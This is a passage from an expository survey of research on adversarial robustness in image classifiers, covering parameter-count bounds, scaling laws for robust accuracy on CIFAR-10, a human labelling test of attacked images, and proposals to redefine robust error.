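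Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. They suggest that such models may not exist yet because networks are too small, as those trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate assumes 14 million images, the whole ImageNet collection. Robust training usually uses the version with 1.28 million images, which would lower the estimate about tenfold. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40, though they expect the relevant number to be larger. With 1.28 million images and a dimension of 40, the estimate would fall to about 50 million parameters, which existing networks already exceed.

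Finally, the theorem concerns training error and L2 smoothness, while the benchmarks measure robust accuracy on new images, mostly under L-infinity perturbations. The bound also does not apply to a network that stops training before it fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke see the success of early stopping in experiments by Rice and colleagues as support for the theorem.

### Classifiers that are too simple and searches that are too long

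A classifier can also be too simple in kind, however many parameters it has. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) assumes that robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, and gives examples in which a robust classifier has to be more complex than one that is only accurate.

In one example, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time, much as in the second distribution of Schmidt and colleagues. With 40,000 such features, the sign of their sum matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. The sum is typically about 800 in absolute value, but an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift it by 20,000, so a classifier that uses this sign fails under attack. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 first undoes the attack, as it does in that distribution.

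Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier gets close to perfect robust accuracy here, however many features there are. Linear classifiers that add up a chosen subset of the features face a trade-off. With one feature, standard and robust accuracy are both 51%. With three, standard accuracy rises to 51.5% and robust accuracy falls to 13.3%. With all 40,000, standard accuracy is nearly 100% and robust accuracy is nearly 0%. The trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers, since rounding removes it without any change to the data.

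Nakkiran's other example resembles Prach and Lampert's construction. An attacker can erase the faint feature that reveals the label, so a robust classifier has to work out the label from the other features by a complicated rule. Prach and Lampert's learner has too few examples to discover the rule, but Nakkiran's classifier fails even if it knows the rule, because applying it takes too long. If the rule is a random function of 40 zeros and ones, the classifier essentially needs a table with 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, entries. Nakkiran concedes that such rules are unlikely in nature and suggests that a rule could instead be hard only for networks of a certain size.

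Even if a network is large enough and has enough data, finding the right weights may take too much computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task where a simple linear rule is accurate and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. But any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many steps to find that classifier. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result from a standard cryptographic assumption. Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has proved that learning to classify photographs robustly is this hard.

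### Measuring the return on computation

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included a million generated images. They grouped the runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each group and fitted a power law:

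$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times(\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%, while electricity use grows almost in proportion to the computation.

Debenedetti and colleagues' best network scored 60.14%. They could not explain why one run reached only 59.92% with a recipe for which Gowal and colleagues had reported 63.58%. That 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain the scaling study's formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration only once and gave no confidence intervals. They found that robust accuracy grew much faster with computation when the training set included generated images.

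Bartoldson and colleagues studied this last point at a much larger scale. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and each network saw nearly every image only once. They used three generators and ran one of them with five different numbers of steps to vary image quality. They measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best dataset to 35.54 for the worst. All the runs used TRADES with a stability weight of 5 and ten-step PGD.

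They then fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The term with N shrinks as the network grows, and the term with D shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term depends only on image quality and never falls below 0.48. A straight line fitted to the same experiments gives robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, where L is the loss. This accuracy is measured under 40-step PGD and tends to be about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

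Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from the formula that the previous record holders were too large for the number of images they had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.11% standard accuracy. It was about one point more robust than an earlier record holder with 267 million parameters that was trained with the same amount of computation. This is further evidence against a threshold at 154 million parameters. Counting the generated images as training examples would not make the threshold fit these results, because nd would then be close to 10¹², far more than the number of parameters in any of these networks.

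The largest run produced the current RobustBench record holder, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% standard accuracy. Its 500 million training samples came from 300 million different generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set. With the FID of the best generator, the formula gives 73.6% for this network. The network's shortfall from 100% breaks down as follows.

| Part of the formula | Robust accuracy lost (points) |
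|---|---|
| Limited network size | 4.4 |
| Limited number of images | 5.6 |
| Part of the constant term that perfect images would remove | 6.1 |
| Rest of the constant term | 10.2 |

Even an infinitely large network trained on unlimited perfect images would therefore reach only about 90% robust accuracy. With images from the best generator in the study, the limit would be about 84%. These limits are extrapolations, since 90% is 16 points above the best network anyone has trained. The straight line relating accuracy to loss also cannot hold everywhere, because it gives 126% accuracy at a loss of zero. A second formula, which also fits the runs with the worst images, has a constant of 0.52, which corresponds to a limit of about 87% on the same line.

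Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, who score about 90% in their test, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, even with unlimited perfect images. The record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹. The estimate is very sensitive to the target because the score barely rises with more computation at that level. With the published constants, 10³⁰ operations give 88.7%, and reaching 88% would take about 1/85 as much computation. It is safer to conclude that scaling up with current generators would fall well short of people, since even 10²⁵ operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as the record run used, would give only about 80% with one of the best existing generators.

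The two studies give different estimates of how much robustness extra computation can add. The record network used about 34 times as many operations as the largest runs by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their power law predicts a gain of about two points from that increase, but the record network was 13.6 points more robust than their best one. More and better images probably account for much of the difference. Still, in both studies each additional point takes far more computation than the one before.

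*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that image models' failure rate fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random noise, masks and corrupted or restyled pictures, but not attacks that search for the worst change within a perturbation budget. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, for text classifiers, the computation needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% grew more slowly than the classifier's size N, roughly as N^0.60. As a share of the computation used to train the underlying language model, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Neither study tests the predicted limit on CIFAR-10.

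### The human test

To find out whether people could do better than the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group labelled the attacked version of each image and later the unaltered one, working at their own pace over several days. For each label, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked versions and got 44% right.

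The three people correctly classified an average of about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 90.46% by assuming that people would also correctly classify the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had added features of another animal. In the others, people could not make out any object clearly. The table gives percent accuracy before and after removing the invalid images.

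| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| People, estimated | 90.46 | 96.46 |

The test has several weaknesses. It used only three labellers, all from the group whose prediction was being tested. They received only brief instructions, so practised labellers might do better on such small, blurry pictures.

The attack was designed to fool the network, not people. An attacker who could optimise images against a person would probably fool that person more often, so 90.46% is likely too high an estimate of human robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figures do not represent how people would perform under such an attack. The estimate also assumes that people would classify all of the other 7,371 images correctly, which pushes it up further.

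Some of the human errors had nothing to do with the attack. The network's standard accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies 632 test images without any alteration. These are among the 2,629, and AutoAttack may not have altered them, since it normally works only on images that the network still classifies correctly. People's accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, but they still mislabelled more than a tenth of them. If the difference is 25 percentage points, the attack explains only about 660 of their roughly 950 errors.

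Removing the invalid images also favours the network, because all 727 come from the images it got wrong. Nobody checked the 7,371 it got right. Some of those may have changed class too, in which case the benchmark counts a wrong answer as correct. The 79.49% figure is therefore probably too high.

The predicted limit of about 90% and the human estimate of 90.46% agree closely, but this is weak evidence that they have the same cause. The human figure depends on which network the attack targeted, because a more or less robust network would have produced different images. The test better supports a more modest claim, that an L-infinity change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a CIFAR-10 image shows. Invalid images make up 28% of the network's errors under attack, and excluding them still leaves a gap of about 17 points between the network and people.

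### Small changes that alter what people see

This effect also occurs with high-resolution photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to compute small L2 changes that strongly altered which category people saw. Changes computed from ordinary networks did not have this effect. The "wormholes" of the title are nearby images that people place in a completely different category. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because their networks only approximate human vision and may miss some wormholes.

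A likely explanation is that an attack on an ordinary network can exploit non-robust features that people ignore, while an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. If so, images that people misread will become more common in the benchmark as networks improve.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already described two opposite kinds of error. A network is too sensitive if its answer changes while the picture still shows the same thing, and too invariant if its answer stays the same after the picture has changed to show something else.

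Suppose ε* is the size of the smallest change that makes people see a particular 3 as a 5. A network that keeps answering "3" for all changes up to a budget larger than ε* must misclassify that 5. A budget smaller than ε* avoids this error, but a change that exceeds the budget and leaves the digit a 3 may then fool the network. No budget prevents both errors unless the distance measure agrees with human judgement, and the usual norms do not. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure that agrees is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour rule using it would label every picture correctly.

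They demonstrated the problem on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, an algorithm found the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it within the budget. They also altered some digits by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label. The table gives the success rates in percent. The rate for unaltered digits was zero.

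| L-infinity budget | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

They then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by the algorithm and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate correctly guaranteed that the network would keep the original label, but that label no longer fitted most of the pictures.

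These results also limit what we can conclude from the distances Yang and colleagues measured. They found that every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 from every training digit of another class. A test digit changed by 0.3 is still more than 0.5 from all of them, yet people sometimes read it as another digit. A wide gap between the classes in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that much smaller changes preserve the label.

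The MNIST budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the rates in the table don't measure how often CIFAR-10 images change class. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem to appear in other image tasks once networks became robust enough, and the human test suggests that it has begun to appear in CIFAR-10.

### Redefining robust error

Under the definition of a successful attack that Gilmer's group used, a network that changes its answer when the correct answer changes has made no mistake. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, carried this idea over to label probabilities. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y for picture x, and q(y|x) the network's estimate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. For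 one picture x, the usual robust error and their replacement, which they call SCORE, are

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{x'}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,q(y|x')\big)$$

where x′ ranges over all the permitted alterations of x. The usual error compares the network's answer on the altered picture with the truth about the original. SCORE compares it with the truth about the altered picture.

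Suppose a blurry picture shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a permitted change lowers this to 0.6. A network that outputs exactly these probabilities has a usual error of 0.23 on this picture and a SCORE error of zero. The usual error is lower if the network stays at 0.9, so minimising it favours answers that change too little.

Under the new definition, the classifier that gives the true probabilities everywhere has the lowest possible standard error and zero robust error. The conflict disappears even in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, where the Bayes-optimal rule fails every attack by the usual definition but gives the correct label at every altered point.

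SCORE needs the true probabilities at altered pictures, and nobody knows these for photographs. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a true distance measure and bounding the SCORE error in terms of the usual one, R:

$$|R-C|\ \le\ R_{\text{SCORE}}\ \le\ R+C$$

Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over the data. The upper bound justifies ordinary adversarial training, since lowering R also lowers the limit on the SCORE error. But once R falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower bound on that error, because the network has become smoother than the true probabilities.

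In a one-dimensional experiment with a known distribution, C was about 0.12, and the SCORE error began to rise at about the point where the usual error fell below C. Pang and colleagues suggest this could help explain robust overfitting, but do not claim the explanation is conclusive.

If no permitted change alters the true probabilities, C is zero and the two definitions give the same number, so the redefinition cannot remove any trade-off. C is probably above zero on CIFAR-10, since the human test found invalid images, but people could still correctly label most of the images the network got wrong under attack.

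In practice, Pang and colleagues changed the training loss from KL to a squared error. Trained with a million generated images, their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time. The AutoAttack evaluation still used the original labels, so the result supports the new loss but does not test the new definition. A benchmark based on SCORE would need the true label probabilities for every altered image, and a classifier that could supply them would already have solved the task.
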